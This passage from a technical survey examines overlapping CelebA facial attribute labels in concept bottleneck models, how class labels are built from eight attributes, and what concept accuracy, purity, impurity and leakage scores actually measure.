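A classifier can make contradictory predictions even when the dataset's labels are consistent. The same team tested an ordinary classifier on FH37K, a dataset with 22 attributes for facial hair and baldness whose labels people had checked for contradictions. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative labels, fell from 79.2 percent to 48.5 percent when every logically inconsistent prediction counted as wrong. Two existing CelebA classifiers lost only about 2.5 points in the same kind of test, partly because CelebA's attributes are less detailed. FH37K also requires exactly one answer in groups such as beard length, so a classifier can fail by giving none.

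### Labels that share visible evidence

Park and He found a correlation of 0.683 between high cheekbones and smiling across all of CelebA, although the two aren't linked by definition. Together with the published counts, that means about 81 percent of smiling faces have the label "high cheekbones", compared with 13 percent of the others. Smiling doesn't change bone structure, but *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* (2018) suggested that a person who smiles is more likely to be seen as having high cheekbones, and that this may add noise to the labels.

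Classifiers trained on these labels seem to pick up the same cue. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) altered images to change one classifier's output and measured how much the outputs of other classifiers changed with it. A classifier compared with itself scores 1. The score was 0.90 for smiling and high cheekbones, and 0.33 for smiling and a slightly open mouth. The second link is probably weaker because people also open their mouths to speak or sing.

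In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained to recognise blond hair. For each attribute, they computed a concept direction, which points from the network's internal activity on images without the attribute to its activity on images with it. The directions for smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth were very similar.

Neither experiment proves that the labels depend on the same evidence. A classifier could learn to use a smile as a proxy for cheekbones even if the annotators had judged cheekbones correctly. But the two annotators in the earlier audit by Wu and colleagues agreed on cheekbones no better than chance, so it is doubtful that the labels recorded a separate, well-defined judgement of cheekbones that the classifier could have learned instead.

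### Labels that share part of their meaning

Lipstick and heavy makeup have the strongest positive correlation that Park and He found, at 0.802. About 98 percent of faces with heavy makeup have lipstick, while 80 percent of faces with lipstick have heavy makeup. This difference makes sense because people rarely apply a lot of makeup without lipstick, but lipstick alone doesn't count as heavy makeup. Heavy makeup doesn't logically require lipstick, though, since someone could wear heavy eye makeup and leave their lips bare.

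The correlation of 0.802 between lipstick and heavy makeup comes partly from gender, because both labels are almost confined to women. Lipstick correlates with "male" at −0.789 and heavy makeup at −0.667. Among faces not labelled male, the correlation between lipstick and heavy makeup falls to about 0.6, calculated from these three correlations and the label counts. The two labels are still closely linked among women, but 0.802 overstates how much one has to do with the other.

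### Labels that only occur together

Mustaches go with "male" for biological reasons and neckties by custom, but a different selection of photographs could weaken either link.

The same is true of lipstick and "no beard". *SwordBench* gives the probability of "no beard" given lipstick as 99.91 percent, far enough above the base rate of 83.4 percent to indicate a real link. But the "male" label explains this link. Only 139 of the 118,165 faces not labelled male have a beard, so 99.88 percent of them are beardless, and knowing which of them wear lipstick adds almost no information about beards.

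Erogullari and colleagues use "beard" and "necktie" as their example of correlated concepts, but Park and He report correlations of only 0.060 to 0.103 between neckties and facial-hair attributes. If mustaches and neckties both depended on "male" and had no further connection, their correlation would be about 0.08. That is within the reported range, so the two may be correlated only because both appear on men.

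Many such links form what Erogullari and colleagues describe as two distinct blocks in the correlation matrix, one of attributes associated with men and the other with women. Correlations within the blocks vary in strength. In Park and He's figures, goatees and sideburns correlate at 0.513 and double chins and "chubby" at 0.534, but "young" correlates with lipstick at only 0.252 and hardly at all with smiling, although all three are in the same block. The blocks can also be overinterpreted. *Beyond Identity* concluded from its correlations that most male faces in CelebA have a beard, but by the counts only 39 percent do.

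The next table compares one pair for each kind of overlap. The correlations in the second and third rows come from Park and He, and the remaining values follow from those correlations and the counts in *SwordBench* and *LogicNet*. The last row covers only the training images.

| Kind of overlap | A | B | B among all images | B among images with A | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
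| Logical exclusion | mustache | no beard | 83% | 3% | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| Shared evidence | smiling | high cheekbones | 46% | 81% | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Shared meaning | heavy makeup | wearing lipstick | 47% | 98% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Occurring together | mustache | male | 42% | 99.96% | 0.24 | 0.05 |

"Mustache" and "male" have the highest conditional probability and the lowest mutual information. None of the measures shows which kind of overlap a pair has, so identifying it requires knowing what the labels mean and how the annotators applied them.

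### Models that use the dependence

Some researchers see the overlap as something a model should exploit. Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, as Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, point out, so a person who corrects the wings has also given the model evidence about the tail. A standard CBM ignores that evidence. It computes the probability of a whole set of concept values as a product,

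P(c₁, …, cₖ | x) = P(c₁ | x) × … × P(cₖ | x)

and an intervention changes one factor while the others stay as they were.

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this independence unrealistic because concepts such as smoke and fire occur together. But the formula allows concepts to be correlated in the dataset. It requires only that, once the image is known, learning one concept gives no further information about another. This can hold for a photograph that clearly shows both a necktie and a man's face, however often the two occur together. The formula fails when the image leaves several related concepts in doubt, as a blurred photograph might.

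*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes two earlier designs that drop the assumption. An autoregressive CBM predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each from the image and the concepts before it. A correction then affects later concepts directly, but updating earlier ones requires sampling. A stochastic CBM draws the concepts' raw scores from a joint normal distribution, whose covariances show which scores tend to rise and fall together. Correcting one concept shifts the others accordingly, but the update is approximate.

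Park's model assigns each image a probability of belonging to each of several hidden types, and treats the concepts as independent within a type. In the paper's example, earrings and necklaces go together because both are typical of a dressed-up appearance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face is equally likely to be dressed up or casual, and that dressed-up people wear each item with probability 3/4 and casual people with probability 1/4. The probability of a necklace is then 1/2. If someone confirms that the earrings are present, the probability of "dressed up" rises to 3/4, and the probability of a necklace rises to 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625.

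On CUB, this model reached a task accuracy of 72.4 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for a standard CBM with yes-or-no concepts and 69.9 percent for the better of two stochastic versions. Park did not test the model on CelebA, despite the example with faces.

De Felice and colleagues object that stochastic CBMs also pass on spurious correlations. Their alternative arranges the concepts in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, so a correction affects only the concepts downstream. An algorithm proposes the graph from the data, and a language model then sets the direction of uncertain arrows or deletes them. On CelebA, with "mouth slightly open" as the class to predict, this model reached 74.7 percent task accuracy, the same as a CEM and above the 72.2 percent of a stochastic CBM. De Felice and colleagues also report larger gains from interventions, but CelebA has no known causal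 graph, so they ordered the corrections using the graph their own method had produced.

Two experiments with coloured digits show that researchers disagree about whether a good model should learn the links between concepts in its training data. Raman and colleagues paired each digit with one colour and checked whether a model's internal representation of "digit 2" was closest to that of its colour. CEMs missed 13 percent of these matches on average, which Raman and colleagues count as a failure to capture a known relationship. De Felice and colleagues made all odd digits green during training and reversed the colours for the test. They count the link between colour and oddness as an error, and their language model removed it from the graph. When a person then supplied the correct digit, their concept model judged odd and even correctly about 90 percent of the time, the largest improvement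 among the models tested. However, its image encoder had still learned the false link, as had the encoders of all the other models.

### Which overlaps a model should use

Using dependence between concepts is easiest to justify when the link comes from their meaning. If a person confirms a goatee, the model should drop "no beard", and heavy makeup is good evidence of lipstick in almost any collection of photographs. But a model trained on CelebA also learns the annotators' habits. About 33 percent of faces labeled bald are also labeled as having a receding hairline, compared with 7 percent of the others, so a stochastic CBM may learn to raise the probability of "receding hairline" after someone confirms "bald". Under the rule in *LogicNet*, it should lower that probability. Causal graphs are also poorly suited to definitions. De Felice and colleagues let the language model answer that one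 concept changes the other, the reverse, or that there is no causal relationship, but a goatee rules out "no beard" by definition rather than by causing a change.

Chen and colleagues instead treat overlap as redundancy. Their method ranks concepts by their mutual information with the class, minus their average mutual information with the concepts already chosen, so that a person can correct the most useful ones first. This works well for their example of "red breast" and "red chest", which mean the same thing. But the score can't distinguish synonyms from different attributes that often occur together, such as wearing a necktie and being male. A model that keeps only the top-ranked concepts may therefore have no necktie value for a person to correct.

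Whether correcting "smiling" should change a model's prediction for "high cheekbones" depends on whether the aim is to predict the label or the concept. If a person corrects "smiling" to "no", that is good evidence that CelebA's label for high cheekbones is also "no", and a model that updates its prediction accordingly will gain concept accuracy. But if "high cheekbones" is meant to describe bones, the update is a mistake, because the bones are the same whether or not the person in the photo smiles.

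For labels that merely occur together, the benefit lasts only as long as new photographs resemble the old ones. Suppose a model wrongly labels a woman in a necktie as male, and someone corrects "male" to "no". Only about 29 training images without the label "male" show a necktie, so a model that relies on the link between the two labels will now give the necktie a lower probability and may wrongly predict that it is absent. A clear view of the necktie might outweigh this if the model has learned to rely on the image, but 29 examples give it little chance to learn that.

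## How CelebA labels are turned into a classification task

A concept model needs a class to predict, and CelebA has no suitable one. The dataset identifies the person in each photograph, but attributes such as a smile or an open mouth are little help in identifying someone. Some researchers use a single attribute as the class, as De Felice and colleagues did with "mouth slightly open". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues combined eight attributes into one class when they introduced CEMs in 2022, and several later papers have reused or altered their method.

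### Eight labels as a binary number

The method starts by ranking the 40 attributes by balance, meaning how close each one comes to being present in exactly half of the images. The eight most balanced attributes, a₁ to a₈, have the value 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Side by side, these values form a binary number, and its decimal value is the class:

class = 128a₁ + 64a₂ + 32a₃ + 16a₄ + 8a₅ + 4a₆ + 2a₇ + a₈

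Eight binary attributes allow 2⁸ = 256 classes, numbered from 0 to 255. The model gets concept labels for only the first six attributes, although the class depends on all eight.

The 2022 paper gives this rule without naming the eight attributes, but they can be reconstructed from the counts Wu and colleagues published for duplicate photographs. The table lists the eight most balanced attributes among those 10,136 images and the disagreements from the two consistency experiments described earlier.

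| Attribute | Given as a concept | Labelled "yes" | Duplicate pairs that differ (of 5,068) | Annotators differ (of 1,000 faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | yes | 50.0% | 196 | 141 |
| Mouth slightly open | yes | 48.6% | 178 | 17 |
| Wearing lipstick | yes | 48.2% | 159 | 133 |
| High cheekbones | yes | 46.8% | 343 | 512 |
| Male | yes | 44.3% | 12 | 23 |
| Attractive | yes | 55.7% | 482 | 377 |
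| Heavy makeup | no | 39.5% | 249 | 181 |
| Wavy hair | no | 33.9% | 441 | 299 |

The first seven attributes are well ahead of the rest, but wavy hair is only just ahead of arched eyebrows, with 3,436 images to 3,378. The duplicates are also just 5 percent of the dataset, so wavy hair appears to be the eighth attribute on the full CelebA, but this isn't certain.

On CelebA-HQ, a smaller, high-resolution selection of the same photographs, the eighth attribute is arched eyebrows. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists it with the other seven as the attributes closest to 50 percent. Two papers that use "the eight most balanced attributes" may therefore refer to different sets. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses that phrase for tests of image generators on both CelebA and CelebA-HQ.

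Suppose a woman's photograph has the labels smiling, mouth slightly open, wearing lipstick, high cheekbones, attractive and heavy makeup, but not male or wavy hair. In the order of the table, her values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so her class is 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 4 + 2 = 246. The six concepts narrow the class down to 244, 245, 246 or 247. To choose among these, the model has to predict the heavy makeup and wavy hair labels from any other information that passes through its concept layer.

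If the annotator had not found her attractive, she would be in class 242. A prediction counts as correct only when all eight values are right, so a prediction with seven correct values scores the same as one with none.

To save computing time, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also kept only every twelfth image, about 16,900 in all, and reduced each to 64 by 64 pixels. They used 70 percent of these images for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.

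### Later versions of the task

Each attribute has the value "yes" in exactly half of the 256 possible classes, but the photographs are not spread evenly among them because the attributes depend on one another. For example, few faces labelled male are also labelled as wearing lipstick and heavy makeup. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used the task again in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* and found only 230 of the 256 classes among their 11,818 training images. They described the classes as highly imbalanced and said this made the task very difficult. Even if the images had been divided equally, each of the 230 classes would have had only about 51.

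In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used both the original task and a simpler one that computes the class from the six concept attributes alone, which gives 2⁶ = 64 classes and makes the concept set complete. They call the simpler task "CelebA" and the original "CelebA-incomp", so their "CelebA" results are for the 64-class task, not the 256-class one.

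Yan and colleagues used CelebAMask-HQ, which adds outlines of facial parts to CelebA-HQ, and kept only the 96 classes with at least 20 training images. Those classes still cover 29,449 of the collection's 30,000 images, so most of the other combinations are rare. Their model uses 38 concepts instead of six, covering all of CelebA's attributes except "attractive" and "male".

| Version | Classes | Concepts | Class attributes missing from the concepts |
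|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 256 possible, 230 found in training | 6 | apparently heavy makeup and wavy hair |
| Cai and colleagues | 64 | 6 | none |
| Yan and colleagues | 96 | 38 | attractive and male |

"Attractive" has been removed from the concepts but is still one of the eight values that determine the class, so a model must still predict whether the labelling company's staff found a face attractive. A person can no longer see or correct that prediction. "Male" is also missing from the concepts, but lipstick, mustaches and neckties remain and provide much of the same information.

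### Which accuracies can be compared

Two of these papers report accuracies for the same construction, with six concepts, 256 possible classes and the same reduction of the dataset:

| Model | Task accuracy in 2022 | Task accuracy in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 26.8% | 25.4% |
| CBM | 25.1% | 24.2% |
| Hybrid CBM | 30.2% | 35.4% |
| CEM | 30.6% | 34.9% |

A hybrid CBM's bottleneck also includes numbers that have no concept labels. The best result in 2025 was 36.9 percent, from a CEM trained to make better use of interventions.

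The CEM scored more than four points higher in the later paper, although its design was the same. The later experiments used longer concept vectors, gave the concept error ten times as much weight, and changed the learning rate. A new model that beats a published CEM result by four points may therefore be ahead because of better settings. Comparisons within one paper are safer, provided that its authors tuned every model with similar care.

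In both papers, the CEM did better than the ordinary network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the 2022 result as evidence that concept embeddings can be interpretable without sacrificing performance. But the concept labels in this task are six of the eight digits of the class label. Training on them gives the CEM feedback on each of those digits, while the ordinary network gets feedback only on the whole class. Concept labels could easily help on this task without helping when classes are defined in some other way.

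Results from the other versions of the task are not directly comparable with each other or with the 36.9 percent on the original task, so a higher figure is not evidence of progress. On the 64-class task, Cai and colleagues report 41.7 percent for a CEM and 50.1 percent for their own model, which tries to remove irrelevant information from the concept vectors. Yan and colleagues report between 31.4 and 42.4 percent for concept models on their 96 classes, where an ordinary linear classifier on the same image features reached 39.1 percent.

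Cai and colleagues may have compared concept alignment scores from two different versions of the CelebA task. This score measures whether images that a model represents similarly also share a concept label. They report 79.471 for a CEM on the 64-class task, and the 2022 paper reported 79.47 on the 256-class task. The two papers' scores for a CEM on CUB also match to two decimal places, so the CelebA score for the CEM may come from the 2022 paper. If so, comparing it with the new model's score of 84.4 is not fair.

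In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026), three models reach between 51.2 and 53.2 percent accuracy on CelebA. The paper's dataset description mentions only that CelebA provides face-attribute concepts. Without a definition of the class, these accuracies can't be compared with any of the others.

### How consistent the class is

A class made from eight labels is less consistent than any one of them, because changing a single label changes the class. The difference can be estimated from Wu and colleagues' counts. The calculation below does not appear in any of the papers, and it assumes that wavy hair is the eighth attribute.

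Across the 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs, the eight attributes have 2,060 disagreements in total. If every disagreement fell on a different pair, 2,060 pairs would have different classes, and the share with the same class would be

1 − 2,060 / 5,068 = 59%

At the other extreme, the disagreements could fall on the same pairs as far as possible. "Attractive" alone differs on 482 pairs, so at most

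1 − 482 / 5,068 = 90%

of the pairs can have the same class. These two limits require no assumption about how the disagreements are related. If the disagreements on different attributes are independent, the share is the product of the eight rates of agreement:

0.905 × 0.965 × 0.961 × 0.969 × 0.932 × 0.998 × 0.951 × 0.913 = 66%

Disagreements on different attributes are probably not quite independent. A staff member who saw a smile in one copy but not in the other may also have changed the label for high cheekbones. Disagreements that occur together in this way would raise the figure above 66 percent.

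The same product for Wu and colleagues' two annotators is much lower:

0.623 × 0.983 × 0.859 × 0.867 × 0.488 × 0.977 × 0.819 × 0.701 = 12%

Two people who labelled the same face would thus put it in the same class about one time in eight. Even if their disagreements about different attributes fell on the same faces as often as possible, they would agree on the class of at most 49 percent of faces, because they disagreed about high cheekbones on 512 of the 1,000. Replacing wavy hair with arched eyebrows leaves the duplicate estimate at 66 percent and lowers the annotator estimate to 11 percent. For the 64-class version, the two estimates are 76 and 22 percent.

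The 66 percent agreement does not necessarily limit a model to 66 percent accuracy on the original task, because a model can match one label more often than two independent labels match each other. Suppose annotators would call a certain face attractive 80 percent of the time. Two independent labels would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent, while a model that always answered "attractive" would be right 80 percent of the time. If the doubt about each attribute were spread evenly over all faces, the best possible accuracy would be about 81 percent. If the doubt were confined to a few faces on which the labels were coin tosses, the limit would be 66 percent.

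Other differences could move the limit in either direction. If both copies have the same mistake, it does not count as a disagreement, and a model can learn to repeat it and be marked correct. But the models work from tiny images, which may not show details that the staff could see. The duplicates may also not be typical of CelebA, since they circulated widely enough to appear more than once.

CEMs reached 35 percent in 2025, so the 12 percent figure is not an upper limit. CEMs are trained on some of the labelling company's answers and tested against others, so they can learn how its staff used terms such as "high cheekbones". The two annotators had no such examples to follow.

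All published accuracies on the original task are far below 66 percent. Inconsistent labels therefore can't account for most of the errors, and the small images and scarce training examples probably matter more.

### The class comes from the labels under test

On CUB, a bird's species does not depend on how annotators labeled its wings. If the wing labels were wrong, a model that relied on them would have trouble identifying the species, so task accuracy provides some outside check on the concept labels. It does not provide this check on CelebA, because the class is computed from the concept labels themselves and an error in them carries over to the class.

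Suppose the woman in class 246 does not have high cheekbones, and the staff gave her that label because she was smiling. Her class should then be 230. A model that judged every concept correctly would predict 230, and the test would mark both the cheekbones concept and the class wrong. A model that treated a smile as high cheekbones would be marked correct on both. High concept accuracy and high task accuracy are therefore not separate pieces of evidence that a model has detected the concepts.

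Unpredictable labels lower task accuracy. If the annotators had decided "attractive" by coin toss, no model could predict that part of the class better than chance. But labels that are wrong in a consistent way don't lower accuracy like this, and may even raise it by making the class easier to predict from the image.

In the 64-class version, the class depends entirely on the six concept labels. A model could round its six concept predictions to 0 or 1 and use the resulting binary number as the class, without learning how concepts relate to classes. Its task accuracy would then be the share of images on which all six rounded predictions match the labels.

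This also magnifies small differences in concept accuracy. The CEM that Cai and colleagues trained predicted 87.2 percent of the concept labels correctly, and their own model predicted 88.6 percent. If errors on the six concepts were independent, these rates would give task accuracies of 0.872⁶ = 44 percent and 0.886⁶ = 48 percent. About half of the new model's 8.4-point lead in task accuracy could therefore come from a 1.4-point gain in concept accuracy.

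Interventions on this version are circular too, because each correction gives the model one of the six labels that define the class. Cai and colleagues found that their model approached 100 percent task accuracy as they corrected more concepts, and took this as a sign of reliable concept representations. But correcting all six concepts determines the class, whether or not the labels describe the face. A person who entered what they saw would often get lower accuracy, since they may disagree with the labels for cheekbones or attractiveness.

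### How far the original purpose justifies the task

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built the task to study what happens when the concepts leave out information that the class requires, and did not present it as a test of whether CelebA's labels are true. Circularity does little harm to that purpose, because they computed the class themselves and so knew that it depended on exactly two attributes missing from the concepts. Even arbitrary labels would work for such an experiment, as long as a model could predict them from the image and every model had the same ones.

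However, the six concepts still contain some of the missing information. If the missing attributes are heavy makeup and wavy hair, lipstick largely predicts heavy makeup. Based on the overlap figures given earlier, guessing that exactly those faces with lipstick have heavy makeup is right for about 90 percent of faces. Guessing that nobody has wavy hair is right for about 66 percent. Both guesses must then be right for at least 56 percent of faces, so a model with correct values for the six concepts could reach that task accuracy without any other information about the image.

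The CBMs in the table reached about 25 percent. Correct values for the six concepts could have added at least 31 points, so a large part of their error came from getting those concepts wrong. The CEM's advantage may also come partly from predicting them better. In a 2025 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured concept prediction with a score that is 50 percent for random guesses and 100 percent when a model ranks every image with a concept above every image without it. The CEM scored 87.8 percent and the CBM 80.1 percent.

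The CEM's settings weighted concept errors ten times as heavily as the CBM's, which could explain some of this gap. The missing attributes may also have caused it, by pushing the CBM to distort its six concept values to pass on information about makeup and hair. The accuracies alone don't show how much each contributed. A fairer test would train each model on both the 64-class and the 256-class task with the same images and settings, and compare how much accuracy each lost when the class began to depend on the two missing attributes. Cai and colleagues ran interventions on both versions, but their main table of accuracies covers only the 64-class one.

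The defence also does not cover broader claims about the results. The 2025 paper calls the task "face recognition", although none of its classes is a person. Cai and colleagues take their gain on the 64-class version, where no concept is missing, as evidence of robustness "in real-world scenarios with diverse visual variations". Each of those classes is just a combination of the six concept labels, so the gain shows that their model reproduces all six together more often.

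## What concept scores measure when labels overlap

A model can predict a concept label correctly without detecting the concept, and overlap between labels makes this easier. CelebA's lipstick and heavy makeup labels are a useful test case because both are common and they match on about 90 percent of faces. Concept accuracy can't show whether a model detects the concept, so researchers have devised other scores, but overlap affects those too.

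### High accuracy from a proxy

Suppose a detector for heavy makeup responds only to the lips. It answers "yes" whenever there is lipstick, and it recognises lipstick perfectly. According to the overlap figures given earlier, 1,000 typical CelebA faces divide like this:

| | Heavy makeup | No heavy makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 376 | 94 |
| No lipstick | 8 | 522 |

The detector is right about 376 + 522 = 898 faces, so its concept accuracy for heavy makeup is 89.8 percent. That would not look suspicious, since the CBM that Huang and colleagues trained on CelebA averaged 91.1 percent over its concepts. But the detector is wrong on all 102 faces where the two labels differ, so reporting accuracy on those faces separately would expose the proxy.

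When Huang and colleagues masked the background of the CelebA images, their CBM's concept accuracy fell from 91.1 to 87.5 percent and its task accuracy from 51.2 to 30.0 percent. The model may therefore have relied partly on evidence outside the face. However, the masked images look different from the training images, which could lower accuracy on its own. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

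Alshami and colleagues checked more directly in CBM-Bench whether models used the wrong part of an image to predict a concept. They used attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction, and measured the share of the contribution that fell inside the concept's outline. On Pascal-Part, one of their datasets, which outlines parts such as ears and wheels, only 5 to 10 percent fell inside the right part, depending on the model and the type of map.

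According to the published sizes, the average part covers 5.4 percent of the image, so a map spread evenly over the whole image would do about as well. Yet five of the six models predicted 96 or 97 percent of the part labels correctly. An animal's body is good evidence that it has ears, so the models may have used the body as a proxy. However, the maps are only estimates, and the three types of map ranked the models quite differently.

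Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, 2023) found that high correlation between concepts increases the risk that a model cannot tell them apart. They report promising first results from loss weighting, which makes some errors count for more during training. In the makeup example, one could give extra weight to the 102 faces for which the labels differ.

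### High accuracy on rare attributes

Rare attributes raise concept accuracy even without a proxy. About 4 percent of CelebA's training images are labeled "mustache", so a model that always predicts "absent" is right about 96 percent of the time for that attribute, and 98 percent of the time for "bald".

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) call accuracy unsuitable for such concepts and use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random image with the concept a higher score than a random image without it, with ties counting as half. A model that always answers "absent" gets an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

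AUC corrects for a label's rarity, but a detector can still score well by recognising a correlated attribute. A detector that recognised men perfectly but used no information about facial hair would get an AUC of 0.80 for "mustache", because almost every face labelled with a mustache in CelebA is also labelled male. The lipstick detector would get 0.91 for heavy makeup.

Rare labels also inflate the concept accuracies in CBM-Bench. Alshami and colleagues report concept accuracies of 98 to 99 percent on PartImageNet, which has 40 part concepts and 158 classes, and call them near-perfect. But the average part appears in fewer than 8 percent of the training images, so always answering "absent" would score about 92 percent. On Pascal-Part, where the same strategy would score about 91 percent, the minimal CBM had a concept accuracy of only 77 percent but the highest task accuracy of the six concept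 models.

### Purity

CBM-Bench includes a purity score, which is meant to show whether each true concept corresponds to one predicted concept and not to several. It starts from the variation of information (VI), a distance between a label and a prediction:

VI = H(label | prediction) + H(prediction | label)

H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. The score converts each distance into an agreement between 0 and 1, and then compares the two predictions that best match each label:

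agreement = 1 / (1 + VI)

purity = average over all labels of (best agreement − second-best agreement)

If a model perfectly detects two concepts that are each present in half of the images and agree on 90 percent of them, the VI between a label and its own prediction is 0, so their agreement is 1. Knowing one concept leaves an uncertainty of −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits about the other. The VI between a label and the other concept's prediction is twice that, 0.938, so their agreement is 1 / 1.938 = 0.516. Purity is therefore 1 − 0.516 = 0.484, even though the model makes no mistakes.

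The appendix that defines the score does not give the logarithm's base. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the same perfect model would score 0.39. Even when two balanced concepts are independent, perfect detectors have a purity of only 0.67, because the VI between one concept's label and the other's prediction is 2 bits.

The score can still detect a proxy. If both detectors respond to lipstick, their predictions are identical, so the best and second-best agreements are equal and purity is 0. But the formula doesn't use the names of the concepts, so a model with its "lipstick" and "heavy makeup" detectors swapped would score 0.484, the same as a perfect model.

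### Impurity scores that allow for overlap

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, addressed this problem by using the true labels as a baseline. For their oracle impurity score, they train a small network to predict the label of concept j from the model's representation of concept i, and record its AUC. They do the same starting from the true label of concept i. With k concepts, the score is

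oracle impurity = (2 / k) × √(sum over all i and j of (AUC from representation − AUC from label)²)

If two balanced labels agree on 90 percent of images, each predicts the other with an AUC of 0.9. Perfect detectors of the two labels predict each other's labels with the same AUC, so their impurity is 0. The next table applies the purity and oracle impurity formulas to three imaginary models with two balanced concepts. In the third model, each output rounds to the right answer but also encodes the other concept, as in the earlier example where 0.98 and 0.91 stood for different birds.

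| Relation between the concepts | What the two detectors report | Mean concept accuracy | Purity | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on 90% | each its own concept | 100% | 0.48 | 0 |
| Agree on 90% | both the same concept | 95% | 0 | 0.14 |
| Agree on 90% | each both concepts | 100% | 0 | 0.14 |
| Independent | each its own concept | 100% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Independent | both the same concept | 75% | 0 | 0.71 |
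| Independent | each both concepts | 100% | 0 | 0.71 |

Oracle impurity gives perfect detectors the right score in both cases, but overlap makes failures look smaller. When the labels already predict each other with an AUC of 0.9, a detector that completely encodes the other concept can raise that AUC by only 0.1. An impurity of 0.14 can therefore come from detectors that totally confuse two overlapping concepts or from detectors with a modest fault on two independent ones.

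Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the score on 3,000 artificial examples with five correlated concepts. In the pure version, a present concept was represented by a random number between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one by a random number between 0 and 0.05. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so the number also revealed which of those concepts were present. Rounding the numbers gives the correct labels in both versions, so concept accuracy would be perfect. Oracle impurity, however, was 4.7 percent for the pure version and 22.6 percent for the impure one.

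The niche impurity score measures impurity that is spread over several representations. For each concept, it excludes the representations whose correlation with the label is above a threshold, then measures how well the rest predict that label. The resulting AUC is averaged over all concepts and a range of thresholds. A score of 50 percent should mean no impurity, yet the pure version scored 66 percent and the impure one 72 percent. Unlike oracle impurity, this score does not subtract how well the true labels predict one another, so correlated concepts can raise it even when the representations are pure.

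Both scores remain in use, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). But Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that hard CBMs, which pass only yes-or-no concepts to the class predictor, often had as much oracle impurity as models with substantial leakage. One reason may be that the formula squares the differences from the baseline, so it also counts missing information, such as when a detector is merely inaccurate. Oracle impurity also varied widely when they recalculated it for the same model, because each calculation trains new networks.

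Parisini and colleagues proposed an interconcept leakage score. It measures how much information the predictions for two concepts share, subtracts how much their labels share, and sets negative results to 0, so perfect detectors score 0 even when the concepts overlap.

Scores that compare predictions only with labels cannot show where a detector gets its evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested the two impurity scores on models that differed in how much they used evidence from the wrong region of an image. Both scores indicated that none of the models was impure. A detector that relied on a proxy that always agreed with the label would pass every test in this section except the attribution maps.

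### When a better detector counts as leaking

The CBM-Bench leakage score defined at the start comes from Parisini and colleagues, who call it concepts-task leakage. For each concept, it takes the information that the model's concept prediction gives about the class, subtracts the information that the concept label gives, and divides the difference by the uncertainty about the class. Negative results count as 0, and a model's score is the average over its concepts. The subtraction assumes that the label contains all the information the concept can give about the class, which is false if the label is noisy.

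Suppose two bird species are equally common and only one has black wings. An annotator mislabels the wings in 10 percent of the photographs, at random, while a detector is wrong in 2 percent. The class has 1 bit of uncertainty. The annotator's label removes 0.531 bits of it and the detector's prediction removes 0.859, so the leakage score is the difference, 0.33. This score would rise if the detector became more accurate, even though the detector reports only wing colour. The detector's concept accuracy is only 88 percent, because the test counts it as wrong on most of the annotator's mistakes.

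This happens under three conditions. The class must depend on the actual wing colour, not on the label. Among birds with the same wing colour, neither the annotator's errors nor the detector's may depend on the species. And the detector must make fewer errors than the annotator. A network trained on noisy labels can meet the last condition if the errors are random, because it can't learn to predict them from the image. It will probably learn the annotators' consistent habits, such as applying the "goatee" label broadly in CelebA.

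If annotators' errors depend on the class, the score can be too low. An annotator who recognises a crow and marks its wings black without checking adds information about the species to the label. The prediction can then contain the same amount of information about the species without raising the score.

The argument doesn't apply directly to CelebA, where researchers compute the class from the labels, mistakes included. If a concept label is one digit of the class, the class determines that label, so the label shares as much information with the class as any yes-or-no value with the same frequency could. In the bird example, if the annotator's answer were itself the class, the label would remove the full bit of uncertainty and the better detector only 0.48 bits, so the detector's leakage would be 0.

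The problem can return when a concept label is not a digit of the class, as with 32 of the 38 concepts that Yan and colleagues used, or when predictions are graded rather than yes-or-no. For example, a score for "smiling" that rises with the width of the smile may predict "high cheekbones", another digit of the class, better than a yes-or-no label for smiling can. Under the formula, this counts as leakage, although the width of a smile is arguably part of what "smiling" means.

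Debole and colleagues measured leakage on CelebA differently, by predicting "male" from the other 39 attributes. They ranked these attributes from least to most correlated with "male" and added them in that order. At each step, they trained one simple classifier on the true labels of the attributes added so far and another on the model's predictions for them. The leakage score is the average amount by which the second classifier outperformed the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary CBM scored 0.41 on CelebA and 0.10 on CUB.

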